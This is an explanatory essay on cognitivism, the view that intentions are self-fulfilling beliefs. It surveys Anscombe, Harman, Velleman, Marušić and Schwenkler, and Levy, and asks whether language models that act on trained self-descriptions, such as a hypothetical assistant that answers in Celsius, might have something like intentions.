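# Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs, and whether language models have them

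## What does it mean to say that an intention is a belief?

Philosophers of action explain the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them largely in terms of intention. Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. In the strongest version of this view, the intention is that belief, which is unusual because it helps bring about the event it describes.

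In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considers the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." One student might say it as a forecast, and another because she has decided to fail. Since both use the same words to describe the same event, Anscombe looked for the difference in the justification each could give. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) suggests that the first student might say she has failed every other exam in the class, while the second might say she wants to annoy her parents. The first student's past failures are evidence that she will fail. Annoying her parents is what makes failing attractive to the second student, but on the face of it, it isn't evidence that she will fail.

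The two students could even cite the same fact, such as the difficulty of the exam, as Marušić and Schwenkler point out in *Intending is Believing*. A student who expects to fail takes the difficulty to show that failure is likely, while one who has decided to fail takes it to show that failure is worthwhile, perhaps because failing a hard exam would prove a point.

A cognitivist says that both students believe they will fail, whereas most people would probably say that the forecaster has a belief and the other student has a resolve or a plan. Marušić and Schwenkler go further and say that the other student's intention is her belief that she will fail, which she holds because failing looks worthwhile to her.

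This is surprising because beliefs about the future should be based on evidence. Before she made up her mind, the second student may have had no good evidence that she would fail. She may be a capable student who would have passed if she had decided to. David Velleman, one of the main defenders of cognitivism, distinguishes between accepting a statement so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth, a phrasing that Marušić and Schwenkler borrow.

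A self-fulfilling belief is a belief that is true at least partly because someone holds it. Such a belief need not be an intention. A student who expects to fail an exam might panic at the thought and fail because she panicked, without ever intending to fail. Cognitivists therefore add conditions. Velleman's early definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports it, requires that the expectation be motivated by a desire for its fulfilment and that it represent itself as self-fulfilling in this way. The student's belief doesn't meet the first condition, because she has no desire to fail. Marušić and Schwenkler go further and say explicitly that their view does not extend to beliefs that come true because one holds them. For them, the belief must be based on reasoning about what is worth doing.

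### Three forms of intention

The exam sentence concerns something the student has not yet done, but people also speak of intention in other ways. Anscombe's example of a man working the handle of a pump can illustrate all of them. He is moving his arm up and down intentionally, so the movement is an intentional action. The intention with which he acts is to replenish a house's water supply and poison the people inside. He may also intend to leave town tomorrow, though he has not packed a bag or bought a ticket. That is an intention for the future, the state of having settled on doing something later, as distinct from doing it now or merely wanting to.

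Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" just has several senses, as "bank" does. Holton's lecture handout *Anscombe I* reproduces the passage at length. She worried that a theory built on one form of intention tends to be false of another. Someone who thinks only about plans will say that intention always concerns the future, and will then have nothing sensible to say about the man's arm.

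Cognitivists say the common element is belief. The man believes that he is pumping, has a belief about why, and believes that he will leave town tomorrow. Anscombe probably would not have accepted this. She did hold that people have practical knowledge, meaning that they know what they are doing or will do without having to observe themselves. But on one reading mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought intention and belief belonged to radically different kinds of knowledge. Some of her followers, including Michael Thompson, deny that intention is a mental state. Thompson thinks that someone who intends to bake a cake is already on the way to baking it, however feebly. Most philosophers, though, have taken intention to be a mental state, and cognitivism is usually a claim about what kind of state it is.

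Intention for the future is the natural test of that claim, because the intention exists for a while without the action. Donald Davidson at first tried to do without such a state, but he came to think that pure intending exists. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Since she has not yet done anything, we can ask what her intending consists in.

### What beliefs, desires and intentions do

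Beliefs, desires and intentions are easiest to tell apart by what they do. Beliefs respond to evidence, and people rely on them to work out what else is true and what to do about it. Desires dispose people to act, but only loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, for example, Janet craves a yellow mango but does nothing to get one, because she has run out and isn't willing to go shopping.

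Intentions are less often idle than desires. Marušić and Schwenkler describe Petra, who may want very badly to be in Paris in February and still rationally plan to be somewhere else. If she intends to be in Paris, she arranges to meet her friends there and not in New York. Michael Bratman built his planning theory around this feature. He holds that an intention is a distinct practical attitude, a settled part of a plan. People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they reason from it to the means of carrying it out. A plan in this sense is not a belief, so the planning theory is one of cognitivism's chief rivals.

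Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by their direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the shopper has made the mistake.

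An intention that is also a belief would have to both direct what a person does and describe it. Many philosophers think nothing can do both. Belief-plus-desire psychology, often called Humean after David Hume, holds in its simplest form that a person acts only from a desire for something together with a belief about how to get it, so belief alone never moves anyone to act. For example, a student might hand in a blank paper because she wants to annoy her parents and believes that failing would annoy them. Davidson's early theory took this form. He held that stating the intention with which someone acts just redescribes the action in terms of such a desire and belief.

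The rest of the debate is hard to follow without distinguishing the student's belief that failing would annoy her parents, which is about means and ends, from her belief that she will fail, which is about her own future conduct. Belief-plus-desire psychology needs the first belief. It can also grant that she has the second, provided that the second plays no part in motivating her. Wayne Davis, for example, defines intending as believing that one will do something on the ground that one wants to do it. That makes him a cognitivist of a sort. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the belief on his account only registers what is going to happen, while the prior desire motivates the action.

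So the disagreement is about whether a person's belief that she will do something is part of what gets her to do it, and if so, how. It is not really about whether agents have desires, since Velleman's theory includes them.

### Three claims that run together

*Why Cognitivism?* (Levy 2018) distinguishes two of the claims that philosophers have defended under the name of cognitivism. Weak cognitivism is the view that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. Strong cognitivism is the view that the intention consists in the belief. In the exam example, the weak claim implies that the student can't intend to fail without believing that she will fail, and the strong claim implies that her intention to fail is just a belief of the right kind.

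In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark argues that intending may require a belief about what one will do, even though the intention is neither that belief nor partly composed of it. Similarly, a planet must orbit a star, but the star is neither the planet nor part of it. Clark accepts weak cognitivism, the view that intending requires such a belief. He rejects strong cognitivism, the view that the intention is at least partly that belief, in part because people describe intentions as fulfilled or unfulfilled and not as true or false.

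Defenders of strong cognitivism count only some beliefs about one's own future behaviour as intentions. Someone may believe that she is about to trip over a step without intending to trip. Marušić and Schwenkler identify an intention with a belief based on practical reasoning, the reasoning by which a person determines what she is going to do, insofar as that is up to her. On their view, she need not have deliberated consciously. It is enough that one can properly ask her what the point of the action is, even if her answer is "for no reason".

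Cognitivism about practical reason is the still stronger view that intentions are a kind of belief and practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning. Bratman found both claims in Velleman's book *Practical Reflection* and named the view in his essay on it, *Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (1999). Theoretical reasoning is reasoning about what is true, such as a detective's reasoning about who committed the crime. If Velleman is right, a student wondering whether to fail is doing a special kind of theoretical reasoning.

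Marušić and Schwenkler accept strong cognitivism about intention but resist this, though they come close to accepting it. They say that practical reasoning addresses a factual question, namely what one is going to do, but deny that it answers the question by collecting evidence. On their view, the premises of practical reasoning show that it would be good for the conclusion to be true, rather than that it is true.

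*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff, 2023) develops the most extreme version. Ratoff calls most cognitivists moderate because they reduce only some parts of practical reason to theoretical reason. For example, they trace the rule against intending incompatible things to the rule against inconsistent beliefs. Radical cognitivists reduce all of practical reason, including desires. They hold that an agent who deliberates is trying to predict herself from the evidence, and that her reasons for acting are part of that evidence. On this view, the student has learned from experience that she tends to annoy her parents for its own sake, so she predicts that she will do it again. She then infers that the most likely cause of their annoyance will be her failing the exam, and this second prediction is her intention to fail.

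For Ratoff, evidence about one's conduct can be a reason to act accordingly only if it leads, in the right kind of way, to the action it concerns. A guest may have learned from experience that he will offend his host, but it would be absurd to count that as a reason to offend him. A serious worry for the theory is that it may be impossible to explain "the right kind of way" without bringing back desire or choice. The weaker forms of cognitivism do not need such an explanation.

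### Language models and what they learn about themselves

The idea of a belief that makes itself true has acquired a new application, because language models sometimes come to behave as their training texts say they behave. A language model is a neural network, a computer system that learns from data by adjusting a great many numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers make one. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to assign a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it:

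P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A trained model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". The model writes by picking a probable token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process on the longer text. The first stage of training, which often uses trillions of words, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

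Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks. To make a chatbot, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, then fine-tune it again using people's rankings of responses. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question and any instructions. The model's weights store what it learned in training, so the prompt doesn't need to repeat it.

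A chatbot's replies read as the words of a character, usually a helpful assistant with a name. This character, the persona, is distinct from the network, since the same network can also write lines for a villain in a story. When a reply contains the word "I", it is unclear whether the word refers to the persona, the network, or nothing.

A trained self-description is a statement about how a model behaves that the model has learned in training. Suppose a company trains a model on news articles reporting that its assistant, Orla, always gives temperatures in Celsius. None of the articles shows Orla answering a question. Later, a user in Boston asks Orla about the weather, in a prompt that mentions neither the articles nor any unit, and Orla replies in Celsius. The model had only the description to go on. If the company had fine-tuned it on thousands of Celsius answers, the reply would be a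 result of practice, and if the prompt had told it to use Celsius, it would have been following an instruction.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that it is a mistake to attribute beliefs or intentions to a language model because it only predicts the next token. The inference fails because the objective that shaped a system is not a complete account of what the system does, and because models are later fine-tuned for other purposes. This rebuts a quick argument against belief in models, but it is not an argument that they have beliefs. The word "predict" doesn't support either side, because assigning a probability to the next token is different from having a view about one's own future conduct.

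There are several possible explanations for Orla's Celsius reply. The articles may have simply led the model to associate the name with the unit, in which case the description caused the behaviour much as the panicking student's dread caused her failure. Or the model may have something like a desire to act as the assistant would, together with a belief that the assistant uses Celsius. Or the description may work as the second student's "I am going to fail this exam" does on the cognitivist's account, as a belief about what one will do that itself leads one to do it. In that case, the model's belief about how it acts would function as an intention.

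## How, on these theories, does a belief bring about the act it describes?

A player may predict that she will lose a match, or she may decide to throw it. Hieronymi (2026) points out in *Prediction and Decision* that she has in some sense the same view of her future either way, namely that she will lose. If the decision is a belief, as strong cognitivists hold, it must, unlike the prediction, get her to miss shots that she could have made.

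The Celsius example leaves the same gap. If Orla's replies come from a belief about how Orla behaves, we still need to explain how the belief produces them. Cognitivists have tried to explain this for people, and they disagree mainly about whether the belief can produce action without a desire.

### Harman's self-referring conclusions

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a detailed account in "Practical Reasoning" (1976), which appears in revised form in Harman (1999), *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*. He describes reasoning as a process in which people change their existing beliefs (theoretical reasoning) or intentions (practical reasoning). The two kinds overlap because, on his view, anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. That makes him at least a weak cognitivist. Marušić and Schwenkler do not count him as a strong one, though he sometimes describes an intention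 as a conception of what is going to happen, which sounds a lot like a belief.

In one of Harman's examples, Judy is going to a party and decides to take a cab rather than the subway, so she forms the intention of walking to the cabstand. She supposes that this intention will lead her to walk there, and that she wouldn't without it. Forming the intention is therefore part of her means of getting to the party. Harman means that she is relying on her intention to have an effect, much as she is relying on the cab to have an engine. He admits that calling the intention part of her means sounds odd, as if she had to make an effort of will, but he isn't claiming that she does.

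He argues from this that intentions refer to themselves. Judy can't reasonably intend to take a cab unless she can reasonably believe she will take one. But she doesn't think she would take one without intending to. Her only ground for the belief is that she has the intention and that it will lead her to take a cab, so the intention has to include the thought that it will be effective.

An intention also has to include some idea of how it will bring about the act. If Ludwig sees that Alice is holding his arm down, he can't simply intend to raise it. He can intend to try, or to push Alice away first. Harman concludes that the full content of a person's intention is that this very intention will lead her, by a certain route, to do the act. If the intention did not refer to itself, she would need a second intention about the first, then a third about the second, and so on without end.

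The argument covers only what Harman calls positive intentions. If Judy had decided to stay at home, her intention would not have caused her to stay, because she would normally have stayed anyway so long as she didn't decide to go out. The intention would still have been useful, because it would have settled the question and let her think about something else.

How an intention causes an act matters, because it can bring about the intended result in the wrong way. For example, Betty intends to kill someone and aims her gun. Her intention makes her so nervous that her finger contracts, and the gun goes off and kills him. Her intention caused his death, but she didn't kill him intentionally. Harman's explanation is that she intended to pull the trigger "in the normal simple way", which isn't what happened.

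This explains why Betty's case doesn't count, but not how an intention normally leads to an act. Harman says that when an act is immediately within someone's power, the intention to do it now leads her to do it without any further step. He insists, reasonably, that intentions are real states with real effects, but he doesn't explain how a conclusion about the future can move an arm.

#### Why self-reference is not enough

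An example that Harman owes to the British philosopher Derek Parfit shows that a belief can have the sort of content Harman gives to intentions without being an intention. An insomniac believes that he will stay awake, and the belief keeps him awake. If he realises this, he comes to believe that he will stay awake because of this very belief, but he still doesn't intend to stay awake. Another man, who has an essay to finish, might believe the same thing about himself and intend to stay awake.

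The obvious difference is that the essay writer wants to stay awake. But Harman thinks that wanting something for the sake of something else is just an intention or a disposition to form one, so explaining intentions by such wants would be circular. He appeals instead to intrinsic desires, such as hunger and thirst, which he treats as basic.

Even these are only loosely connected to particular intentions. Judy might form the intention to stay at home because it is convenient to have the matter settled, and people often keep an intention after the desire behind it has faded. So Harman distinguishes the essay writer from the insomniac by how they reasoned. The essay writer reached his conclusion by practical reasoning, which takes account of his intrinsic desires, while the insomniac used theoretical reasoning, which doesn't.

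A belief can also rest on practical reasons without being an intention. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is in our interest, because God, if he exists, rewards believers. Even if Pascal could adopt the belief at will for this reason, it would not be an intention that God exist, since Pascal doesn't think that God's existence depends on whether he believes in God.

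Harman then changes the example so that Pascal is certain God will send him to heaven if he believes that God will. In that case, Harman says, deciding to believe that God will send him to heaven is no different from deciding to go there. If the belief only improved Pascal's chances, it would be separate from the intention, and he could intend only to try to get there.

Harman ultimately holds that to intend something is to conclude, through practical reasoning, that this very conclusion guarantees it will happen. This excludes the insomniac's belief, which doesn't come from practical reasoning, and Pascal's belief in God, which doesn't guarantee anything.

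The definition runs into trouble with side effects. A sniper who decides to shoot at a soldier knows that the shot will heat the barrel of his gun and alert the enemy. If he draws one big practical conclusion covering all of this, the definition implies that he intends to alert the enemy, which he doesn't. Harman adds two rules to avoid this result:

- Where theoretical reasoning alone can reach a conclusion, a person should reach it that way. The sniper therefore only predicts the heat and the noise.
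- A person should not predict a decision that she could make instead. The sniper therefore can't treat pulling the trigger as something he merely expects of himself.

Harman adds both rules because the definition would otherwise give the wrong answer, so they are weak evidence for it. But the rule against predicting one's own decisions is independently plausible. Someone who says "I'll probably have another drink", when she could decide whether to have one, seems to be avoiding the question. Marušić and Schwenkler call such forecasting a form of bad faith, a term they take from Jean-Paul Sartre.

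### Beliefs with the power to guide action

People seem to do some things intentionally for no particular reason, such as humming while they wait for a bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to defining intentions by the reasoning that produces them. Harman's later view, in "Willing and Intending" (1986), instead defines an intention by its effects, as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself move one to act by shaping one's practical thinking.

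An example from the 1976 essay illustrates such guidance. Carol agrees to read a paper to some economists in St. Louis in a year's time. She hasn't chosen a topic or a hotel, and she may not know where she will travel from. But since she takes it as settled that she will read a paper there, she writes one, sends it to her commentator and orders plane tickets. She works out each step from what reading the paper there will require. The insomniac's belief, by contrast, keeps him awake without his drawing any practical conclusions from it, so the later definition seems to need no condition on where the belief came from to exclude him.

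The Encyclopedia attributes the same kind of view to the philosopher Kieran Setiya, on which the belief itself helps motivate the act. Setiya and others also think that a person's reasons can be part of what she intends. Carol might believe that she is going to read the paper because the economists need to hear her criticism of their work. If she then read it only for the fee, she would not have done everything she intended.

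This view has the advantage of giving belief a role in producing action, but it does so by making the power to motivate part of the definition. A defender of belief-plus-desire psychology could reply that a belief with this power is just a belief accompanied by a desire. To answer, a cognitivist would need to explain why some beliefs about one's own future have this power and others don't.

### Velleman and the desire to know what one is doing

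Velleman supposes that every agent has a standing desire to know what she is doing as she begins to do it, and that a belief about what she will do can bring about the act through this desire. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this with Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. If she expects to go to bed, she will be right about what she is doing only if she goes. Her desire to know therefore adds to her motivation to go to bed, and since she was undecided, this may be enough to make her go. If she had expected to stay up, the same desire would have added to her motivation to keep reading.

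As Velleman presented it in 1989, this theory involves two desires. One is the desire for the expectation to come true. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) uses the insomniac to show why Velleman needs this desire. We wouldn't say that the insomniac intends to stay awake, but saying so would be much more plausible if a desire to stay awake lay behind his belief. The other is the general desire for self-knowledge, which moves people to do what they expect to do. Tamsin's wish for sleep might lead her to expect that she will go to bed, and her wish to know what she is doing then helps bring her to do it.

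A critic could fairly object that this is a belief-plus-desire explanation. Tamsin wants to know what she is doing, believes that she is going to bed, and acts to make that belief true. This explanation differs from the usual kind because the same desire can support almost any act, depending on what she expects to do.

Velleman later replaced the desire with a sub-personal aim, one that belongs to the workings of a person's mind and need not be anything she wants. Similarly, the eye muscles adjust the lens to produce a sharp image whether or not the person is interested in optics. This change makes the theory easier to apply to people who don't seem to care much about self-knowledge. It doesn't remove Bratman's promiscuity problem, the objection that the same tendency should move people to fulfil expectations they would rather not fulfil.

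#### A will that nobody designed

In a 2007 paper, Velleman argued that a creature could acquire the capacity to have intentions by accident. He defines an intention as an agent's commitment to the truth of a description of what it is about to do, where the commitment reliably causes the description to come true. He thinks the human will is a spandrel, which is the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's word for a feature that arises as a by-product of other features. *Velleman's spandrel* is a critical discussion of his argument.

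The argument starts with curiosity, a drive to understand what goes on in one's surroundings. It then adds self-awareness, through which a creature realises that its own behaviour is part of what goes on there. A creature with both will want to understand its own behaviour. Unlike an observer of the weather, it can affect what it is trying to understand. Presumably the next step is that it can satisfy its curiosity by settling on a description of what it will do and then acting accordingly. It then has something that works like an intention, although neither curiosity nor self-awareness evolved for that purpose.

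*Velleman's spandrel* objects that Velleman never says what curiosity and self-awareness are for. Knowing about the environment wouldn't help a creature survive unless the knowledge affected its behaviour. If curiosity exists because it leads to more effective action, its practical function comes first, and Velleman has less reason to say that the will is fundamentally a matter of knowledge. The objection seems right about the history of the will, but it doesn't challenge the claim that curiosity and self-awareness are enough to produce one, which is more relevant to what else might have intentions.

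### Two opposite predictions that are both accurate

Velleman also uses self-fulfilling belief to explain why people feel free when they make up their minds. Some invented numbers make the idea easier to follow. Let *p* be Tamsin's confidence that she will go to bed, from 0 (certain that she won't) to 1 (certain that she will). Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she actually goes, given that she has this confidence. Suppose that

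*f*(*p*) = 0.05 if *p* is less than 0.5, and

*f*(*p*) = 0.95 if *p* is 0.5 or more.

Her self-prediction is accurate if her confidence equals the chance that results from it, that is, if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a value of *p* is a fixed point of the function.

If Tamsin's confidence is 0.3, the chance that she goes to bed is only 0.05, so she has overestimated it. If she notices this and lowers her confidence to 0.05, the chance stays at 0.05 and she is right. If she starts at 0.6, the chance is 0.95, and she can be right by raising her confidence to match. There are no other fixed points, because *f* never takes any other value. So Tamsin can accurately predict either that she will almost certainly go to bed or that she almost certainly won't.

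This depends on how her expectations affect her. The table gives the accurate predictions for some other versions of Tamsin.

| Tamsin's situation | Chance that she goes to bed | Accurate self-predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Torn between bed and her book | 0.05 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Stuck to her armchair with glue | 0, whatever *p* is | 0 |
| Exhausted | 0.95, whatever *p* is | 0.95 |
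| Only moderately responsive to her expectations | 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, Tamsin has a 20 per cent chance of going to bed if she is certain that she won't, and an 80 per cent chance if she is certain that she will. Yet only one prediction is accurate. For two to be accurate, her chance of going to bed would have to rise by as much as her confidence does between them, but it rises by only 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point of confidence. A belief can therefore influence behaviour a good deal without giving the believer a choice of accurate predictions.

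Velleman calls that choice epistemic freedom, the "freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong" (quoted in Fernandes). The torn Tamsin still runs a 5 per cent risk of being wrong whichever way she predicts, but she would run no risk if the two chances were 0 and 1.

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber gives an example in which you think that a woman can read your mind and will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. If you believe it, you will be right, and if you don't, you won't have missed a truth. Reaber observes that theoretical rationality seems to leave open whether you should believe it. In his other version, she snaps her fingers if and only if you don't believe that she will, so you will either believe something false or miss a truth.

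Someone can have epistemic freedom even if the future is determined. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's distinction between two senses in which the future might be open. It is causally open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world don't fix what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't fix how one must describe the future to describe it correctly. Tamsin's future might be open only in the epistemic sense. A friend who knew her well enough might be sure that she will conclude she is staying up and then stay up. Even so, if she had concluded she was going to bed, she would probably have gone.

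Velleman makes the same point with an example adapted from Anscombe, in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient. The nurse will go wherever the doctor says. All the doctor's evidence may prove that the patient will end up in one particular place, but part of that evidence shows that the doctor would have been right if he had named another. In Velleman's view, people who are deliberating notice that they could truthfully say any of several things about what they will do, and they mistake this for the metaphysical possibility of doing any of those things.

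On this explanation, the exhausted Tamsin can't decide to go to bed, because she can accurately predict only that she will go and so has no epistemic freedom. According to Fernandes, Velleman accepts that people can't decide to do what they already have very strong motivation to do. That is hard to believe, since someone who runs out of a burning building could surely have decided to.

Fernandes also argues, more generally, that Velleman confuses being justified in forming a belief with being justified in holding it once formed. Once Tamsin believes that she is going to bed, she has evidence for it, because she knows that she believes it and that believing it will probably make it true. Before she believes it, she has no such evidence. She knows only that she would be right if she believed it, and that she would also be right if she believed the opposite. Fernandes thinks the account therefore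 assumes that people at least seem able to form beliefs at will, and that this apparent ability needs explaining as much as the feeling of freedom does.

She thinks accounts based on ignorance are more promising, and draws on conditions for deliberation that the philosophers Levi and Kapitan proposed. On this approach, Tamsin's decision is not a belief, and she feels free partly because she doesn't yet know what she will decide.

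James Joyce and Jenann Ismael keep the idea that decisions are beliefs but change what the beliefs are about. For them, Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she decides to go to bed. The belief makes itself true in roughly the way that saying "I promise" makes a promise. No desire is needed to make it come true, because having the belief is all there is to deciding. But Fernandes notes that their account still needs a mechanism by which the decision leads to the act.

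An intention and a mere prediction can also have the same function *f*. Let *p* be the insomniac's confidence that he will stay awake, and suppose that *f* has the same values as it does for the torn Tamsin. Then two predictions would be accurate for him too, and if he could bring himself to expect sleep, he would probably sleep. Since he and Tamsin have the same function, something else must make her belief an intention, such as why she holds it.

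### Beliefs held because the act is worthwhile

Marušić and Schwenkler start with why the person holds the belief. They agree that her beliefs help to determine what she does. They say that when it is up to her whether she will do something, the question of whether she will do it has whatever answer she gives it. Many of the beliefs they call intentions would therefore be self-fulfilling in the broad sense. But they deny that intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs, because they think being self-fulfilling is not what makes a belief an intention.

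Holton's notes on Velleman include an example from Langton that helps explain the denial. A box contains a square of card, and you learn that the card has whichever colour you believe it has. If you believe it is red, you will be right, and likewise for blue. But it is doubtful that you could form either belief on that basis, or that you should. The notes also mention William James's example of leaping between rocks, where a climber might make the leap only if he is confident he will. He has at least some reason to believe it, since the belief could get him across.

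Marušić and Schwenkler don't want intentions to be leaps of faith like the climber's, and they reject the view that a belief's usefulness can be a good reason to hold it. On their account, the climber may conclude that he will jump on the grounds that jumping is worthwhile, perhaps as the only way home, but not on the grounds that believing he will jump would be worthwhile.

For the same reason, they would presumably disagree with Harman about Pascal and heaven. They hold that an intention is a belief that a person is committed to making true, and that the reasons for an intention are reasons for doing the intended act. Pascal's reason is a reason for having the belief, and he doesn't have to do anything further for the belief to come true.

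The commitment shows in how people respond to difficulty. Someone who merely predicts that she will finish a marathon should become less confident when she learns that the course is hilly. Someone who intends to finish may train on hills instead. She may also decide the race is no longer worth the effort, but that is a practical reason for changing her mind. In the notation used for Tamsin, she can raise her own *f* instead of lowering *p*. Marušić and Schwenkler allow that evidence matters in other ways. Jack, who is thinking of going to the cinema, needs to know whether the film is showing. He uses this information to decide whether going would be worthwhile, not to predict whether he will go.

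They also reject the objection that a belief can't motivate people the way an intention does. But their account relies heavily on the notion of "commitment", and a critic could reasonably ask whether someone can be committed to making a belief true without also wanting to, or having a plan in Bratman's sense.

### Conditions for an intention

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions that a belief might have to meet to be an intention. None of the authors accepts all five in quite the same form.

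1. The belief is about one's own conduct. Velleman, Setiya, and Marušić and Schwenkler all require this, as does Harman in 1986. Harman's 1976 definition is looser, since it requires only that the conclusion guarantee that "something will happen", which is how Pascal could intend to go to heaven.

2. The belief causes the conduct, at least when things go well. Velleman requires this, and so do Setiya and the later Harman, who speak of a power to motivate. In 1976 Harman required it for positive intentions only. Marušić and Schwenkler think that a person's beliefs help to determine what she does, but they don't treat this as what makes a belief an intention.

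3. The belief causes the conduct through its content, so that the person does the thing because it is what she believes she will do. Harman's 1976 version is that the intention must lead to the act by the route it specifies, which rules out Betty's nervous finger. In his later view and Setiya's, the belief works through practical thought, and in Velleman's theory it works because the person tends to do what she expects to do.

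4. Prior evidence did not settle the belief. For Marušić and Schwenkler, evidence about what will happen anyway is bound to be inconclusive if the matter is up to the agent. Velleman asks for less. The evidence may be conclusive, as it was for the doctor, so long as the agent would also have been right to believe something else. Harman's rule of leaving to theoretical reasoning whatever it can establish has a similar effect. Setiya holds that beliefs in general need prior evidence but exempts some intentions, perhaps those of people who know how to do what they intend. Ratoff's radical cognitivists would reject the condition altogether, because they think that deliberating is predicting oneself from evidence.

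5. The belief answers to reasons for acting, so that the person would tend to give it up if the act no longer seemed worthwhile. This is central for Marušić and Schwenkler, and it is how Harman excluded the insomniac in 1976. Velleman's nearest equivalent in 1989 is that a desire for the belief to come true must lie behind it. Harman's 1986 definition doesn't require the belief to have come from practical reasoning, only that it guide action through practical thought afterwards.

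## Why think that intentions are beliefs and not desires or plans?

A belief could meet all five of these conditions and still not be an intention, if intending were a separate state that the belief accompanies. Cognitivists argue that intending is not a separate state, based on how people ordinarily talk about their intentions, make up their minds and plan. Marušić and Schwenkler admit that these facts don't prove that intentions are beliefs, and claim only that strong cognitivism explains them most simply. So each argument depends on strong cognitivism explaining a fact better than its rivals do, and some of the rival explanations are quite good.

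### Saying what one intends

Levy's *Why Cognitivism?* quotes a conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice imagined. A man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend says he will enjoy it. The man replies that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The friend is baffled, and thinks the man should have said that he intends to go if he is not in prison.

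Grice concluded that when we say without qualification that someone intends to do something, we suggest that he doesn't doubt that he will do it. Cognitivists can explain this if intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. A man who says he intends to go somewhere, and then says he doubts that he will, has claimed to have a belief and then revealed that he lacks it.

Davidson answered that the belief may come from saying that one intends to do something, not from the intention itself. People who tell others what they will do invite them to rely on it, so they shouldn't say it unless they believe it. Levy develops this using Grice's own notion of a conversational implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without strictly saying it. Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. For example, "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not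 make it" doesn't sound odd to Levy. The concert conversation may sound odd only because the man didn't mention the police until his friend had replied. If he had mentioned them at once, his friend would have been surprised but not confused.

Levy also proposes a test that doesn't depend on a listener. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" is absurd even as a private thought, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. If intending entailed believing, it should be just as absurd to decide to do something without believing that one will do it. Levy doubts that it is, and cites Anscombe's example of a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but is determined not to. Cognitivists can deny that he really intends to hold out, but his state of mind isn't obviously incoherent.

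Marušić and Schwenkler instead think that "I intend" works like "I believe". When Marko says "I believe that it is raining", he usually conveys that he isn't quite sure, since otherwise he would just say that it is raining. On their view, "I intend to go to Peter's party" conveys similar doubt, and someone who has fully made up his mind says "I will go". This explains the mountaineer example, but it also weakens Grice's argument, because the friend had no reason to be baffled if "I intend" normally signals some doubt.

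They rely more on the plain statement "I will go". People usually express an intention by asserting that they will do the thing, and an assertion expresses a belief. The simplest explanation, they say, is that the belief and the intention are the same state. They also ask what Davidson thinks a person could say to express her intention if "I will go" expresses only a belief.

Levy replies that people use such sentences to express many different attitudes. A five-year-old who says "I am going to be prime minister" is expressing a wish. Levy adds that these remarks may not be assertions at all. Some philosophers think that saying "I have a splitting headache" is more like groaning than reporting a fact, which would explain why the speaker needs no evidence for it and why others rarely challenge it. "I'm going to open the window" might express a plan in the same way.

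Another of Anscombe's examples counts against this second suggestion. If someone says "I'm just going to get up" and stays in bed, we can ask why he didn't get up, and he can't reply that he wasn't talking about the future. But Davidson doesn't need the comparison with groans, because one sentence can express two states. A guest who says "What a lovely present" may express both a belief about the gift and her gratitude, and nobody concludes that gratitude is a belief.

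### Making up one's mind and making plans

Daniel is invited to a wedding, and a friend who wants to share a hotel room asks whether he will be there. Marušić and Schwenkler point out that he will normally answer by thinking about whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he owes it to the couple, rather than by estimating how likely he is to go. He answers "Will I go?" by working out whether to go. If deciding to go just is coming to believe that he will go, that explains why the same reasoning settles both questions.

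The philosopher Sarah Paul thinks Daniel takes a further step, inferring from his decision to go that he will go. Marušić and Schwenkler say this makes the usual practice of answering by deliberating look irrational, because Daniel seems to ignore how effective his decisions are. But most people have a lifetime's evidence that they generally do what they decide to do, so they can make the inference without noticing it. If Daniel had accepted his last six wedding invitations and gone to none of the weddings, an honest answer to his friend would have to mention this, and the inference would become visible. Marušić and Schwenkler say only that people *usually* answer the question by deliberating, which allows for such a case but doesn't favour their explanation of the usual case over Paul's.

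The other main argument is that belief explains why people plan around their intentions. Petra arranges her February around being in Paris, which would be puzzling if she regarded it as an open question whether she would be there. Velleman similarly asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he himself is agnostic about it.

Levy answers that other people can plan on Velleman being there because he has told them he will be. Velleman himself needs only to believe that there is a reasonable chance of it, which is enough for tentative plans. Some plans are not tentative, as when Petra buys a ticket she can't return. But this doesn't show that she has to be sure, because people also spend money on things they merely consider very likely.

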